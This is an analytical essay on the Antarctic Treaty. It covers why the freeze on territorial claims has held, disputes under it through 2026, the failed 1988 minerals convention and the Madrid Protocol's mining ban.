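A better explanation is that the no-gain rule removed the legal reward for being in Antarctica. That reward was strong shortly before the treaty. The CIA's draft assessment *Implications of Soviet Expanson in Antarctica to the US Position* (November 1958) reported that the Soviet Union planned to expand to eight or nine stations, including one on the coast of the unclaimed sector, where the United States had the strongest basis for a claim. It warned that Soviet exploration and mapping there would reduce the relative strength of American rights.

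Washington had planned only a modest programme for the years after the Geophysical Year because, when it made the plan, it expected the Soviets to stay in the part of Antarctica where they already were. The draft now called that programme inadequate and recommended several new stations in the interior and a systematic aerial survey of western Antarctica, so that American maps would come before Soviet ones. Maps were evidence for territorial claims, and each side had to produce more of them because the other was doing so.

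Since the treaty took effect in June 1961, no government has had to build a station in response to a rival's to protect its legal position. The freeze fits the change in behaviour better than Antarctica's poor resources do, because the continent was just as poor before 1961.

This explanation does not fit everything. In 1981 the Argentine armed forces still ran seven of the country's eight permanent stations. The prologue to *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* (Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas, 2025) treats permanent bases as a way for Argentina and Chile to protect their strategic interests. This is partly ordinary politics, since a station is popular at home and gives a country weight at the treaty's meetings, but it may also be insurance in case the treaty ends.

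### No bases, and doors open to inspectors

Article I prohibits military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It allows soldiers and military equipment to support research, because in 1959 almost no one but the military could have flown supplies to the Pole. Article VII allows the Consultative Parties to send observers, at any time, into any station and aboard any ship or aircraft that is loading or unloading in Antarctica. They may also fly over any part of the continent. Every party must notify the others of its expeditions, stations and any military personnel it sends.

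New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, Australia and Britain followed that year, and the United States began in 1964. Klotz counts nine American inspections by the 1988–89 season, each covering different places, and reports that no inspection had raised a question about the military rules. The later American teams did report possible breaches of environmental rules.

It is hard to say how much this clean record proves, because states may have had little interest in militarising Antarctica anyway. Klotz himself asks whether it had ever been militarised, and the CIA had thought the Soviets were unlikely to use it for missiles or submarines. The ban is also incomplete, because warships may still cross the high seas south of 60°.

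In 1959, governments worried more about the next twenty years than about the present, and the right to inspect each other's stations probably helped. That October, The New York Times warned of Soviet launching pads in Antarctica that could "blackmail the entire Southern Hemisphere". Once New Zealanders and Americans could inspect any Soviet station, nobody had to act on such fears. Neither side fortified Antarctica during the Berlin and Cuban crises, which came in the treaty's first two years.

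Demilitarisation alone could not have done this. The Peninsula rivals had a yearly understanding about warships but still clashed at Hope Bay, because stations continued to count towards title. With the legal contest suspended, two of those rivals, Argentina and Chile, have gone much further. Their navies have run a joint Antarctic patrol for nearly three decades, according to Werner and colleagues' volume.

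Inspection has weakened in one respect. According to the prologue to the same volume, the Consultative Parties lack the resources to monitor compliance properly, and some research equipment now has military uses too. An inspector in 1963 could recognise a gun, but it is much harder to tell by looking whether a satellite receiver serves glaciologists, a navy or both.

### Research as a reason to be there, and as the price of a vote

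Science let governments be active in Antarctica without taking anything from their neighbours, but their motives were never purely scientific. Henry Dater, an American official whom Beck quotes, wrote in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". Dater thought that national prestige was at stake and that the United States could not withdraw.

The treaty required new members to do research in Antarctica before they could vote. According to *Diplomatic culture and institutional design*, a study of sixty years of treaty meetings, the high cost of an expedition or a station kept the number of voters small. Newcomers without the money or equipment had to work with countries already established there, and those countries wanted to keep the system as it was. Poland joined in June 1961 but received a vote only in 1977. By late 2025 the treaty had 58 parties,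 of which 29 could vote.

India is a good test case because it began as a critic. It asked the United Nations to take up the question of Antarctica in 1956 and again in 1958, and backed down both times. In August 1983 it joined the treaty, and less than a month later it became a Consultative Party, with a vote. A large country that might have led the opposition now had a share in the existing arrangement. Other excluded states kept complaining, but the vote gave those with money and ambition a way in.

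It also matters for the freeze that two countries can both have a vote, while they can't both hold title to the same coast. When China built a station to qualify for a vote, Australia kept its own vote, though each new vote slightly dilutes the existing ones.

### A veto for everyone

The Consultative Parties decide by consensus, so a measure passes only if none of them formally objects. Claimants therefore don't have to fear that a majority will vote their sectors away, or non-claimants that the seven claimants will join forces to run the continent as owners. Argentina and the Soviet Union would probably not have accepted regular meetings on any other terms.

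Diplomats have built habits around the veto. *Diplomatic culture and institutional design* identifies several of these habits from the meeting papers of 1961 to 2020. Governments first present a new subject for information only, so they can sound one another out before anyone has to take a position. They spend most of their time on the environment and the treaty's own workings, and less on contested matters such as resources. When they agree on something difficult, they word the agreement loosely.

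The study contrasts this account with two others. Many political scientists hold that members stay because they calculate that they would be worse off without the treaty. Others stress that established procedures shape expectations and are hard to change, so members resist reform until some pressure threatens the whole arrangement. The study accepts much of this second view and adds that shared diplomatic habits steer the reforms when they come. All these theories predict that nothing happens in quiet years. Their predictions would differ if a powerful member's interests changed while the habits stayed in place, which has not clearly happened yet.

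A veto has an obvious drawback, as China and Russia are now using theirs to block new marine reserves. It is also only part of why the freeze has held. A veto protects a government from decisions it dislikes, but it cannot stop another government from ignoring the meetings and occupying territory. To be deterred from that, members must expect that it would leave them worse off.

### What would come back if the treaty ended

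Any one state can break the treaty, but doing so would unfreeze its rivals' claims along with its own. If Argentina brought the treaty down, Britain and Chile could again press their claims to the same land. The United States and Russia would be free to make claims of their own, and the ban on military bases would end. Every member can foresee these consequences, and nearly all would be worse off.

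The treaty's thirtieth anniversary in 1991 tested this, because governments could then begin the slow process of leaving through a review conference. Klotz had warned the year before that the treaty might face major revision or even collapse, chiefly because of growing interest in resources. No government began that process, and the Consultative Parties instead issued a declaration, which Beck quotes, saying they were proud of their achievements.

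The fear of reviving every claim would restrain a government less if it believed it was already losing its territory. In June 1981 CIA analysts thought Argentina more likely than perhaps any other country to abandon the treaty if someone threatened its primacy in its own sector, for instance by starting to extract resources there. They wrote that Argentina might then respond with force, although the treaty forbids it. Less than a year later Argentina did go to war with Britain, but over the Falkland Islands rather than Antarctica.

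### The Falklands War

Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and British forces retook the islands by mid-June, after some 900 deaths. The Falklands lie about 500 miles north of the treaty area, but every British research station in Antarctica stood on land that Argentina claimed. On 8 April the British Embassy in Washington asked the Americans to get Argentina to promise to leave those stations alone.

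Thomas Enders, the assistant secretary for Latin America, advised the Secretary of State in *Political Implications of Argentine Military Activity in the Antarctic* (1982) that an Argentine attack was very unlikely. Even if fighting broke out around the Falklands, he put the chance of Argentine action in the Antarctic at no more than one in ten, unless Argentina suffered naval losses so heavy that it looked for any opportunity to strike back.

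His reasons include several of the explanations for the treaty's durability, though he did not mention the veto. He reasoned that seizing the stations would bring no military advantage and, under Article IV, would "neither advance nor consolidate" Argentina's claim. The other parties, probably including the Soviet Union, would strongly oppose it, and the world would condemn an attack on unarmed scientists more widely than it had condemned the invasion of the Falklands. Argentina would also damage or destroy a system it had helped to create and belonged to for 21 years, and whose members were then drafting rules on fish and minerals that favoured them.

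During the 1982 Falklands War, Argentina left the British stations south of the treaty's boundary at 60° south alone, even after a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano on 2 May, killing 323 people. But north of the boundary, Argentine forces had captured King Edward Point on South Georgia, where the British Antarctic Survey had a base, on 3 April. The last British operation of the war removed an Argentine party from Southern Thule, an island less than forty miles north of the boundary.

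The freeze held during the Falklands War, but the war was an easier test than it looks. The southern winter was setting in, and the stations were remote and had no military use. Argentina needed its ships and aircraft elsewhere, and the war lasted only ten weeks. Enders was predicting Argentine behaviour from Washington, so his reasons are not evidence of what the generals in Buenos Aires were thinking. Still, the war shows that violent conflict between two claimants need not spread to nearby territory where their claims are frozen.

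It also points to a limit of the no-gain rule. International law since 1945 has not recognised title won by force, so invading the Falklands could not have improved Argentina's legal case there either. Argentina invaded anyway because it wanted the islands themselves, with their harbour and their people, and troops could give it control of them whether or not the invasion was legal.

### A small game about presence

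A simple example shows why this difference matters. Suppose two states have equally good claims to a prize worth 100 and expect to split it evenly if neither builds a presence. Building one costs a state 15. A state that builds alone gets 80 of the prize and leaves 20 for the other. If both build, they again split the prize evenly. These numbers are illustrative.

| What the states do | If presence earns a share | If presence earns nothing |
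|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 50 each | 50 each |
| One builds alone | Builder 65, other state 20 | Builder 35, other state 50 |
| Both build | 35 each | 35 each |

When presence earns a share, a state does better by building, regardless of what its rival does. If the rival stays away, building yields 65 instead of 50. If the rival builds, building yields 35 instead of 20. Both therefore build and end up with 35, although each would have had 50 if neither had built. A bare promise not to build would be fragile, because either state could gain 15 by breaking it first. CIA analysts described roughly this position in November 1958.

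Under a no-gain rule, a state that builds a station to strengthen its claim spends 15 and gets nothing for it. Neither state builds for that reason, and neither has to trust the other, since a rival that builds anyway hurts only itself. Article IV could therefore leave all states free to build stations, and they have kept building them for other reasons. If research at a station is worth 20 to a state, it will build, because doing so raises its total from 50 to 55. Its rival still has 50 and no reason to respond.

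Now suppose the prize is a harbour or a mine, and the first state there can use it and keep others out. Building there still gives that state no legal title, but it does give it control, so the payoffs return to those in the middle column. Both states race again, even though the no-gain rule is still formally in force.

In many real cases, the law cancels part of a builder's gain and physical control preserves the rest. A lone builder in the example gains 30 over an even split and spends 15 to build, so building is worthwhile if more than half of that gain survives. If presence costs only 5, more than a sixth is enough. Claims to something useful that is cheap to occupy are therefore much harder to freeze than claims to something useless that is expensive to occupy.

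The race can also restart if states expect the freeze to collapse. Suppose both states see a 60 per cent chance that it will, and that whoever is there will then keep what it holds. Building now brings an expected gain of 18 at a cost of 15, so both build. In this example, the rule works only while the states put the chance of such a collapse at 50 per cent or less. This is one reason it helped that the treaty had no expiry date and that leaving it was slow.

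The game leaves out much, including alliances, pride and the chance of war, but it yields a condition that applies well beyond Antarctica. A no-gain rule works where states are competing for legal title rather than control. More exactly, what a state can get just by being present, without any help from the law, must be worth less to it than the cost of being there. Antarctica met that condition in 1959. A station gave its owner control of some huts, an airstrip and the snow around them, and left the rest of the continent as open to rivals as before.

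## What did the freeze leave running, and how strained is it now?

Article IV stopped activity in Antarctica from strengthening any state's territorial claim, but it did not require the claimant states to stop acting like owners, and several never stopped.

### Babies, ballots and gazettes

In late 1977 the Argentine army flew Silvia Morello de Palma, who was about seven months pregnant, to Esperanza, its base at Hope Bay. Her son Emilio was born on 7 January 1978, the first recorded birth on the continent. Chile opened a small civilian settlement, Villa Las Estrellas, in 1984, and a Chilean baby was born that November. Around ten children in all were born at the two countries' bases.

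Both countries also hold elections there. Argentina treats its sector as a department of its southernmost province, and Chile treats its own as a commune. In Argentina's 2023 presidential run-off, Javier Milei won just over 90 per cent of the votes cast by Argentine staff in Antarctica. Australians and New Zealanders also vote from their stations, but their ballots count in their home electorates, so their voting does not imply sovereignty over the territory.

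Britain prefers to assert its claim through administration. In 1962, less than a year after the treaty came into force, it separated its sector from the Falkland Islands and made it the British Antarctic Territory. The territory has no permanent residents, but it has a commissioner, its own stamps and a gazette of its laws and orders. According to the British Antarctic Territory website, the gazette's 62nd issue came out on 24 December 2025.

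Stamps caused disputes in Antarctica long before the treaty. In January 1934 the British ambassador in Washington complained that an American expedition had set up a post office and was using American stamps on land that Britain and New Zealand claimed. The expedition had also not applied for a radio licence or permission to fly. Muntean adds that President Roosevelt, a keen stamp collector, had asked the expedition's leader, Richard Byrd, for a letter from the base.

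Place names work in a similar way. In December 2012 Britain named the southern part of its sector Queen Elizabeth Land, and Argentina, which claims much of the same land, formally protested. Daily Maverick (2026), a South African news site that follows Antarctic politics closely, reported that in late March 2026 Russia, which claims no territory, named about 11 square kilometres around its Russkaya base after a veteran polar explorer, and that a Russian institute promised to get the name onto "all global maps".

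Russia plans to reopen and modernise Russkaya, a station in the unclaimed sector in Marie Byrd Land, and China has submitted an environmental evaluation for its own sixth station, according to *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It describes the two projects as a coordinated effort in the area. Countries have set up other stations with rivals in mind as well. Pakistan set one up in 1991, eight years after India, and named it after Pakistan's founder. It did not last long, largely for lack of money, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *President Trump Wants Greenland. Why Not Antarctica?*

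### Filing for the seabed

Claimants faced a harder choice under the law of the sea. Under the 1982 convention, a coastal state can have rights to the seabed more than 200 nautical miles out if it submits data on the outer limits to a United Nations commission, generally within ten years of joining. A government that filed for the seabed off its Antarctic sector could be accused of enlarging its claim, but if it filed for all its other coasts and left this one out, it might seem to admit that the Antarctic coast was not its own.

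Australia got around this in November 2004 by submitting its Antarctic data with the rest and asking the commission not to examine that part for the time being. Norway did much the same in 2009. Britain, France and New Zealand left Antarctica out and reserved the right to file later. Argentina included its sector in 2009 without asking for a delay, and Chile filed for part of its Antarctic seabed in 2022. The United States, Russia and several other non-claimants wrote that they recognised no coastal state there. The commission has approved no limits off the continent itself.

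Whether filing breaks the treaty depends on what counts as enlarging a claim. Claimants can argue that rights to the seabed come automatically with a coast, so submitting data adds nothing to a claim. Critics can answer that the generous seabed limits of 1982 did not exist when the treaty froze the claims. Australia avoided the question by asking for the examination to be postponed, which fits the spirit of Article IV.

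### Why governments bother

The no-gain rule applies to all of this, but states do it anyway, partly because most of it costs so little. A gazette or a polling station is worth having even if there is only a remote chance that it will matter one day. A cautious legal adviser cannot rule out that the treaty will end and that a tribunal will then count what happened while it was in force, because nobody has tested whether the no-gain rule would outlive the treaty. Britain's Antarctic strategy, set out in a statement to the UK Parliament, promises to safeguard sovereignty by "ensuring the effective administration of the Territory", and effective administration is what judges look for in territorial cases.

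Domestic politics also matters, probably more in South America than in Britain. Since 2010, Argentine law has required schools to use a map that shows the Antarctic sector at the same scale as the mainland. A government that closed Esperanza would lose nothing legally, but it would have to explain the decision to voters who were taught with that map.

Stations, ships and harbours also have uses that do not depend on legal title. Research earns a country a vote under the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica* reports a view among scientists and others that stations and research ships also give a country a geopolitical presence. According to MercoPress (2026), President Milei announced more money in September 2026 for a naval base in Tierra del Fuego, intended to make Argentina a logistics hub for the South Atlantic and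 strengthen its reach towards Antarctica. The base would be legal and would lie north of the treaty area. If the freeze ever ended, it would be far more useful to Argentina than birth certificates from its Esperanza station.

### The call to claim Marie Byrd Land

In March 2026 Declan Ganley, an Irish businessman who chairs the American satellite company Rivada Networks, urged the Trump administration to claim Marie Byrd Land by 4 July, the 250th anniversary of American independence. His essay in The American Mind, *From Alaska to Antarctica*, describes the land as 620,000 square miles, surveyed by Byrd in the late 1920s, that would enlarge American territory by nearly a fifth. Ganley cited the land's resources and the need for satellite ground stations near the poles. He also warned that Russia and China would do in Antarctica what China had done in the South China Sea, where it built on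 disputed reefs and waited for the world to get used to it.

His legal argument was that the treaty halted existing claims but "did not prohibit new ones on unclaimed land". This is almost the opposite of what Article IV provides. Its ban on new claims, as Daily Maverick pointed out in reply, makes no distinction between claimed and unclaimed land, and the basis of claim that the United States reserved does not exempt it from the ban. His historical precedents don't help either, because the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, while Marie Byrd Land has no owner to buy it from.

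Ganley's warning about China deserves more attention. A station in Marie Byrd Land would give China no more title than its Zhongshan station does, so the United States doesn't need a claim to prevent that. But in the South China Sea, China gained control, and it holds its artificial islands even though an arbitral tribunal rejected the legal basis of its wider maritime claims in 2016. A research station on an ice sheet the size of Alaska would give China far less control than an airstrip on a reef beside a shipping lane does. This answers Ganley better than the point about title, though less well if polar ground stations became as valuable as he expects and good sites were scarce.

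The Wall Street Journal published a revised version on 8 April, hours after Daily Maverick sent Ganley questions. The new version said that the treaty does not "permanently" bar future claims, and it dropped the July deadline. The narrower statement is correct but does not support a claim made now, because the United States would first have to leave the treaty, which takes years.

Specialists were unimpressed. Evan Bloom, who led American policy at the treaty meetings from 2006 to 2020, told Daily Maverick that withdrawing would clearly be against American interests because the treaty protects the country's ability to operate across the continent, and that other states would not accept the claim anyway. Alan Hemmings, an Antarctic governance specialist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, noted that American research on the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers already gives the country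 a substantial yearly presence in the sector. Ganley's company has an interest in the matter because its subsidiary sells a satellite service that is supposed to reach the poles.

Independence Day passed without an American claim, and Washington does not appear to have answered Ganley in public. Its actions earlier in the year had suggested that it would not make a claim. In January an American team made an unannounced inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, the rocky stretch of coast where China's Zhongshan station stands. The State Department reaffirmed the treaty when it announced the visit, and Congress voted $700 million for polar research and operations, up from the $500 million the administration first requested. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, took these steps as evidence that policy would not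 change soon, while acknowledging that the administration is quick to change course.

Muntean was the State Department's senior adviser on Antarctica until 2023 and may be inclined to see continuity, but some evidence contradicts his view. At the 2025 treaty meeting, the United States submitted only one paper, the routine notice it files every year as the treaty's depositary, according to Daily Maverick (2025). A year earlier, it had contributed more than a tenth of all working and information papers. A government can keep its legal position and still put much less effort into the meetings.

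### Russian surveys, and what counts as science

The Russian state company Rosgeo has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for years with a ship called the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, which stops at Cape Town on the way. Its seismic surveys send pulses of sound into the seabed and record the echoes from the layers of rock below. Geologists can use the data to study how the continent broke away from its neighbours and how the ice sheet grew, and oil companies can use it to decide where to drill.

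The environmental protocol of 1991 bans all activity relating to minerals except scientific research. The dispute is hard to settle because a ship may use the same equipment and follow the same course whether it is prospecting or doing research. The two differ in their purpose and in what happens to the data afterwards. Because the treaty expects states to share scientific results, a secret survey would look like prospecting, while one that anybody could download would be easier to defend.

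Russia's own language has made its programme look less like research. Rosgeo put the oil and gas it had identified at 70 billion tonnes, or about 500 billion barrels, and research programmes do not normally report their findings that way. Daily Maverick reports that Russian geologists linked to the company called the mining ban a "gentleman's agreement". The figure is an estimate of what the rocks might hold, and nobody has drilled an exploration well to check it. Ganley's essay gives 45 billion barrels for Antarctica's offshore reserves, less than a tenth as much, which suggests that the true amount is very uncertain.

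The United States put the Karpinsky under energy sanctions in February 2024, which Daily Maverick (2025) regards as the first time any state acknowledged that the ship was doing more than science. A British parliamentary inquiry took up the surveys that spring, and alarmed headlines followed in Britain, Argentina and Chile. Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, later called the surveys a violation of international law, but a senator's accusation is not a formal finding by a government, let alone by the treaty's members together. Daily Maverick also found that the Trump administration seemed unsure whether Russia had broken the treaty or only the protocol, and that it had no evident plan for a response.

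On the evidence so far, Russia has probably been collecting commercially valuable information while staying close enough to research to deny a commercial purpose. The surveys don't give it title to anything. But if mining ever became legal, Russia would know better than its rivals where to look, and a no-gain rule could not take that knowledge away.

### What sixty-five years of decisions look like

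The treaty's meetings still produce many texts. Counting them is not very informative, because a count gives a new rule for the whole continent the same weight as the sixth revision of a plan for one small valley. Casper van Elteren of Queensland University of Technology tried to improve on a simple count in *Decisions at the end of the world*, which covers every regular meeting from 1961 to 2025. The paper draws on the meetings' final reports, 6,368 papers that governments and observers submitted, and 793 instruments (the numbered texts that the meetings adopt).

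A language model read the reports one agenda item at a time and answered a fixed series of questions about which papers and instruments belonged together, quoting the passage it relied on. In a separate reading, an AI system went through the instruments themselves to find what each one did to earlier ones. Van Elteren used the results to draw two maps of the same 793 texts. The first links two instruments if the later one refers to the earlier, and the second links them only if the later one amends, replaces or retires the earlier.

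References connect 724 of the 793 instruments in the Antarctic rulebook into a single network. Links in which one instrument changes another connect at most 330, or 224 without seven housekeeping decisions that retired old texts in bulk. Governments therefore revise the rules in separate groups, even though most of the texts are linked by citations.

The binding rules matter most here. Since 1995 the meetings have adopted Measures, which are binding on governments once approved, as well as Decisions about the meetings' own business and Resolutions, which are only recommendations. Of the 279 Measures, 97 per cent concern particular sites, including every one adopted since 2015. Most typically, they update the management plan for a protected area. No Resolution later became a Measure, although lawyers often hope that voluntary rules will become binding in this way.

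This is partly by design. The protocol calls for a review of each protected area's plan at least every five years, so site rules would make up much of the list even if the system were working well. But the review schedule doesn't explain why the parties went a decade without adopting any other binding rule. An annex on liability for environmental damage that the parties adopted in 2005 has still not come into force.

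The study can show only some of the strain because it covers only what reached the meetings. The reports record a collective failure to agree on 41 of 1,595 working papers, under 3 per cent, but this cannot be used as a veto rate because a government that expects a veto may never submit the paper. Another 27 per cent of the papers won agreement without a numbered instrument, so adopted texts also understate what the meetings achieve. A simpler method with fixed rules found 92 per cent of the same changes, which suggests the coding is consistent, but no human readers independently checked it. The maps also do not show whether a revised plan is stricter than the previous one or whether the wildlife is better off.

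### Penguins, krill and new members in 2026

The next meeting, held in Hiroshima in May 2026, is not in the study's data but followed the same pattern. The parties created two protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen more. They also considered listing the emperor penguin as a specially protected species, because the sea ice where it breeds is shrinking. The *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that an overwhelming majority supported the listing, but it failed. The communiqué doesn't name the objectors, but GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* and Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* identify them as China and Russia.

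The listing's action plan targeted local pressures that the treaty's members can manage, in the hope of giving some colonies a better chance against the warming, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The listing would not have saved the ice. It was a fairly modest step that nearly everyone else wanted, but two governments blocked it.

Canada, Belarus and Türkiye asked at the same meeting to become Consultative Parties, and none succeeded. Ukraine has been blocking Belarus, and China and Russia have been blocking Canada, according to Daily Maverick (2026). These blocked applications may matter more for the freeze than the penguin issue, because the prospect of a vote helped to win over critics such as India, and that prospect is worth less if admission now depends on a war in Europe.

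In October, the separate commission that manages Antarctic fisheries, also by consensus, failed at its annual talks to agree on a new marine reserve for the tenth year in a row. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, notes that the commission's members promised a network of reserves in 2009 and have created two. One of the stalled proposals covers the waters off the Antarctic Peninsula. Argentina and Chile, whose claims there overlap, moved it forward this year, so sovereignty is evidently not what is holding it up.

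There was also no agreement on krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat and that trawlers now catch in large quantities. An earlier conservation measure had lapsed because China and Russia blocked it. Several governments said at the 2025 treaty meeting that the region's highest catch in decades had followed.

### A system in decay, or one with smaller ambitions?

Environmental groups think the system is failing. ASOC, a coalition of such groups, called the pace of decisions "dangerously slow" in its *ATCM 2026- Closing Press Release* (2026) and complained that tourism still has no binding rules while visitor numbers surge. The Russian surveys, the block on new members and the limited American contribution of 2025 could also count as evidence of failure. On this view, the freeze survives mainly because nobody has yet had a strong reason to break it, and each blocked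 proposal gives members less reason to care about the system.

The other reading separates the freeze from what the parties have since tried to add to it. China and Russia have used their vetoes in disputes over penguins, krill, reserves and Canada's admission, none of which were about who owns the land. Both countries' plans in Marie Byrd Land are legal under the treaty, and when the United States was worried about other countries' stations, it inspected them, as the treaty allows. The meetings have also become a little less secretive. Walters (2026), in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, reports that the Hiroshima minutes appeared in less than a month, after a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea.

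Britain's recent statements fit this second reading. Parallel Parliament's *British Antarctic Territory* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in March 2026 that there was "no doubt about our sovereignty claim" and, in the next sentence, that the treaty holds all claims in abeyance. In October an MP asked how the overlap with Argentina's claim affected relations between the two countries. Britain had sent marines to Deception Island over the same overlap seventy years earlier, but in UK Parliament's *Argentina* (2026) the government again replied that the treaty holds every claim in abeyance, without mentioning any quarrel.

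The second reading is better supported, at least for now. No party has asserted a new claim or begun to withdraw, which are the acts that would break the bargain. But the two readings are closer than they look, because the veto that claimants rely on for reassurance about their land also stops members from limiting the krill catch. Krill are worth money today, and catching them requires no territory. The freeze was never meant to restrain fishing. That is the job of the fisheries commission, the part of the system that has been deadlocked for ten years.

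## What happened when minerals seemed worth claiming and outsiders wanted a share?

Trawlers can catch krill without anyone settling who owns the nearest coast, but a company that digs a mine or drills an oil well needs exclusive use of one site for decades. It normally gets that right from the state that owns the land. In the 1970s and 1980s, the treaty's members had to work out who could grant such a right in Antarctica. This was the hardest test the freeze has faced, because the land they had agreed not to argue about now looked as if it might be valuable.

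Nobody had found a deposit worth working. Klotz attributes the new interest in Antarctic minerals to fears of shortages elsewhere and to finds such as traces of hydrocarbon gas. *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1989), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, still saw little current interest in exploration. Governments acted early because they feared what a big discovery would do to the treaty if they had no rules ready. In 1977 they agreed to hold off on exploration and exploitation while they worked on rules, and in 1981, in Buenos Aires, they decided to negotiate a minerals agreement. It probably helped that no government yet knew whose sector held anything valuable.

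### Who can license a mine in a place with no agreed owner?

Suppose an American company had found oil in 1985 under the seabed off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. Australia would have said that the company needed an Australian licence and owed Australia royalties. The United States would have said that the coast belonged to nobody, so American permission was enough. Article IV protects both positions without choosing between them. Under its no-gain rule, pumping the oil would not have given the United States title to the territory, but the rule does not settle who would have owned the oil.

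Applying to Australia would not have solved the company's problem. An Australian licence would not have stopped a Soviet company from anchoring its own rig a mile away, because the Soviet Union recognised no Australian rights there. Few banks would have lent against a right that most of the treaty's members denied.

A mine needs somebody with an owner's powers to keep rivals out, set the terms, collect the payments and order a clean-up. Scientists never had this problem, because two teams can study the same glacier without paying anyone.

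### Splitting the owner's powers

After six years of talks, negotiators adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington on 2 June 1988. They left ownership unresolved and divided the powers an owner would have among committees.

A company could begin by prospecting, which covered surveys, small samples and drilling down to 25 metres. It needed no permission from the new institutions, but the state sponsoring it had to give nine months' notice. Under Article 37, prospecting gave a company no right to any minerals, a rule intended to keep a survey from turning into a claim on the deposit. The company could still gain an advantage, because it could keep commercially valuable data to itself for ten years, and longer if its sponsor certified that the data still had commercial value.

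A state that wanted to go further had to ask a commission, made up mainly of the Consultative Parties, to open an area for a particular mineral. A single formal objection would keep the area closed. If nobody objected, a regulatory committee of ten members would take charge of it. Four had to be claimant states, including every state with a claim in that area, and six had to be states without claims, always including the United States and the Soviet Union. The committee would write a contract with the company and could approve it only with two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the claimants and the non-claimants.

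On the Antarctic Peninsula, Britain, Argentina and Chile would all have had seats on the committee, along with one more claimant of their choosing. With all ten members voting, a contract would have needed seven votes, including at least three from the four claimants and four from the six other members. Argentina and Chile could have stopped any mine on the Peninsula by voting together, and so could any three of the non-claimants. A company whose contract was approved would have received an exclusive permit from the committee rather than from a sovereign state.

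Negotiators chose words that each side could read differently. They gave seats to states that "assert rights or claims" in an area, which includes Argentina whether or not its claim is valid. A company would make payments "in the nature of and similar to taxes", so nobody had to decide whether they were taxes. Article 9 repeated the substance of Article IV, and Article 57 barred any tribunal from ruling on it.

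The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this was the first Antarctic agreement to give claimants special rights because they were claimants. In exchange, they would have given up any prospect of exclusive rights to the minerals in their own sectors. The agency thought some might see this as the most serious erosion of the claimants' position yet. It expected arguments about who had gained more to remain inconclusive.

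The compromise also made mining very difficult to start. The agency observed that a state that wants more power to block others must give them more power to block it. Governments also had to negotiate and ratify a separate agreement on liability for damage before anyone could apply for an exploration permit. The convention might have been in force for decades without any mine opening.

### Two governments refuse

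The convention never came into force. Article 62 required ratification by 16 of the 20 Consultative Parties that had taken part in the final session, including every state needed to fill the committees for every part of Antarctica. The article names no countries, but each of the seven claimants had a guaranteed seat on the committee for its own sector, and the United States and the Soviet Union had seats on every committee. All nine therefore had to ratify.

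On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the minerals convention. France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the initiative in August. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the two leaders acted because they considered mining incompatible with protecting Antarctica and wanted a comprehensive regime that prohibited it. Public opinion was moving the same way. Greenpeace had been running a protest base in Antarctica since 1987, and the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled oil in Alaska two months before Hawke spoke. Australia was also being asked to share control of minerals it regarded as its own, so it gave up less by refusing than a purely environmental account would suggest.

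Many other governments were still willing to go ahead. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* lists 19 signatories, including the other five claimants and both superpowers. China and Japan signed after Hawke's announcement. It lists no ratifications.

The convention needed all seven claimants to ratify it, so Australia's frozen claim let it stop mining across the whole continent, including in sectors it did not claim. A suspended claim can therefore give its holder considerable power even if no court ever upholds it, because the other parties need the holder's consent to whatever arrangement follows.

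### The ban, and what really changes in 2048

Governments negotiated the replacement quickly, in one session in Chile in late 1990 and three in Madrid in 1991. They adopted *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol, on 4 October 1991, and it came into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7, a single sentence, bans everything to do with minerals except scientific research.

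Article 7 sets no end date for this ban, though many people believe it runs out in 2048. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, for example, calls it a "fifty-year moratorium". By 2016 the mistake was so common that the treaty's members adopted a resolution to correct it, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). They reaffirmed the ban in 2023, and the American embassy told Daily Maverick that it does not expire "in 2048 or any other year".

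The procedure for amending the protocol changes on 14 January 2048. Until then, every Consultative Party has to agree to an amendment. From that date, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt a change by a majority of the protocol's parties, including three-quarters (20) of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The change then takes effect only when three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 states.

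Each of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 keeps its veto after 2048. The rule also requires three-quarters of all Consultative Parties, but that is only 22 of today's 29, fewer than the 26 whose agreement is already needed. The three-quarters requirement would add nothing unless the number of parties rose to 35. Only Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, which gained their vote after 1991, lose a veto.

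Article 25 sets a further condition that applies both before and after 2048, as the official notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* confirm. Nobody can lift the ban unless binding mining rules are in force, including an agreed way to decide whether a mine is acceptable. Those rules must also protect the interests of all the states covered by Article IV. Anyone who wants to mine must therefore first secure agreement on such rules, which the negotiators of 1988 spent six years working on.

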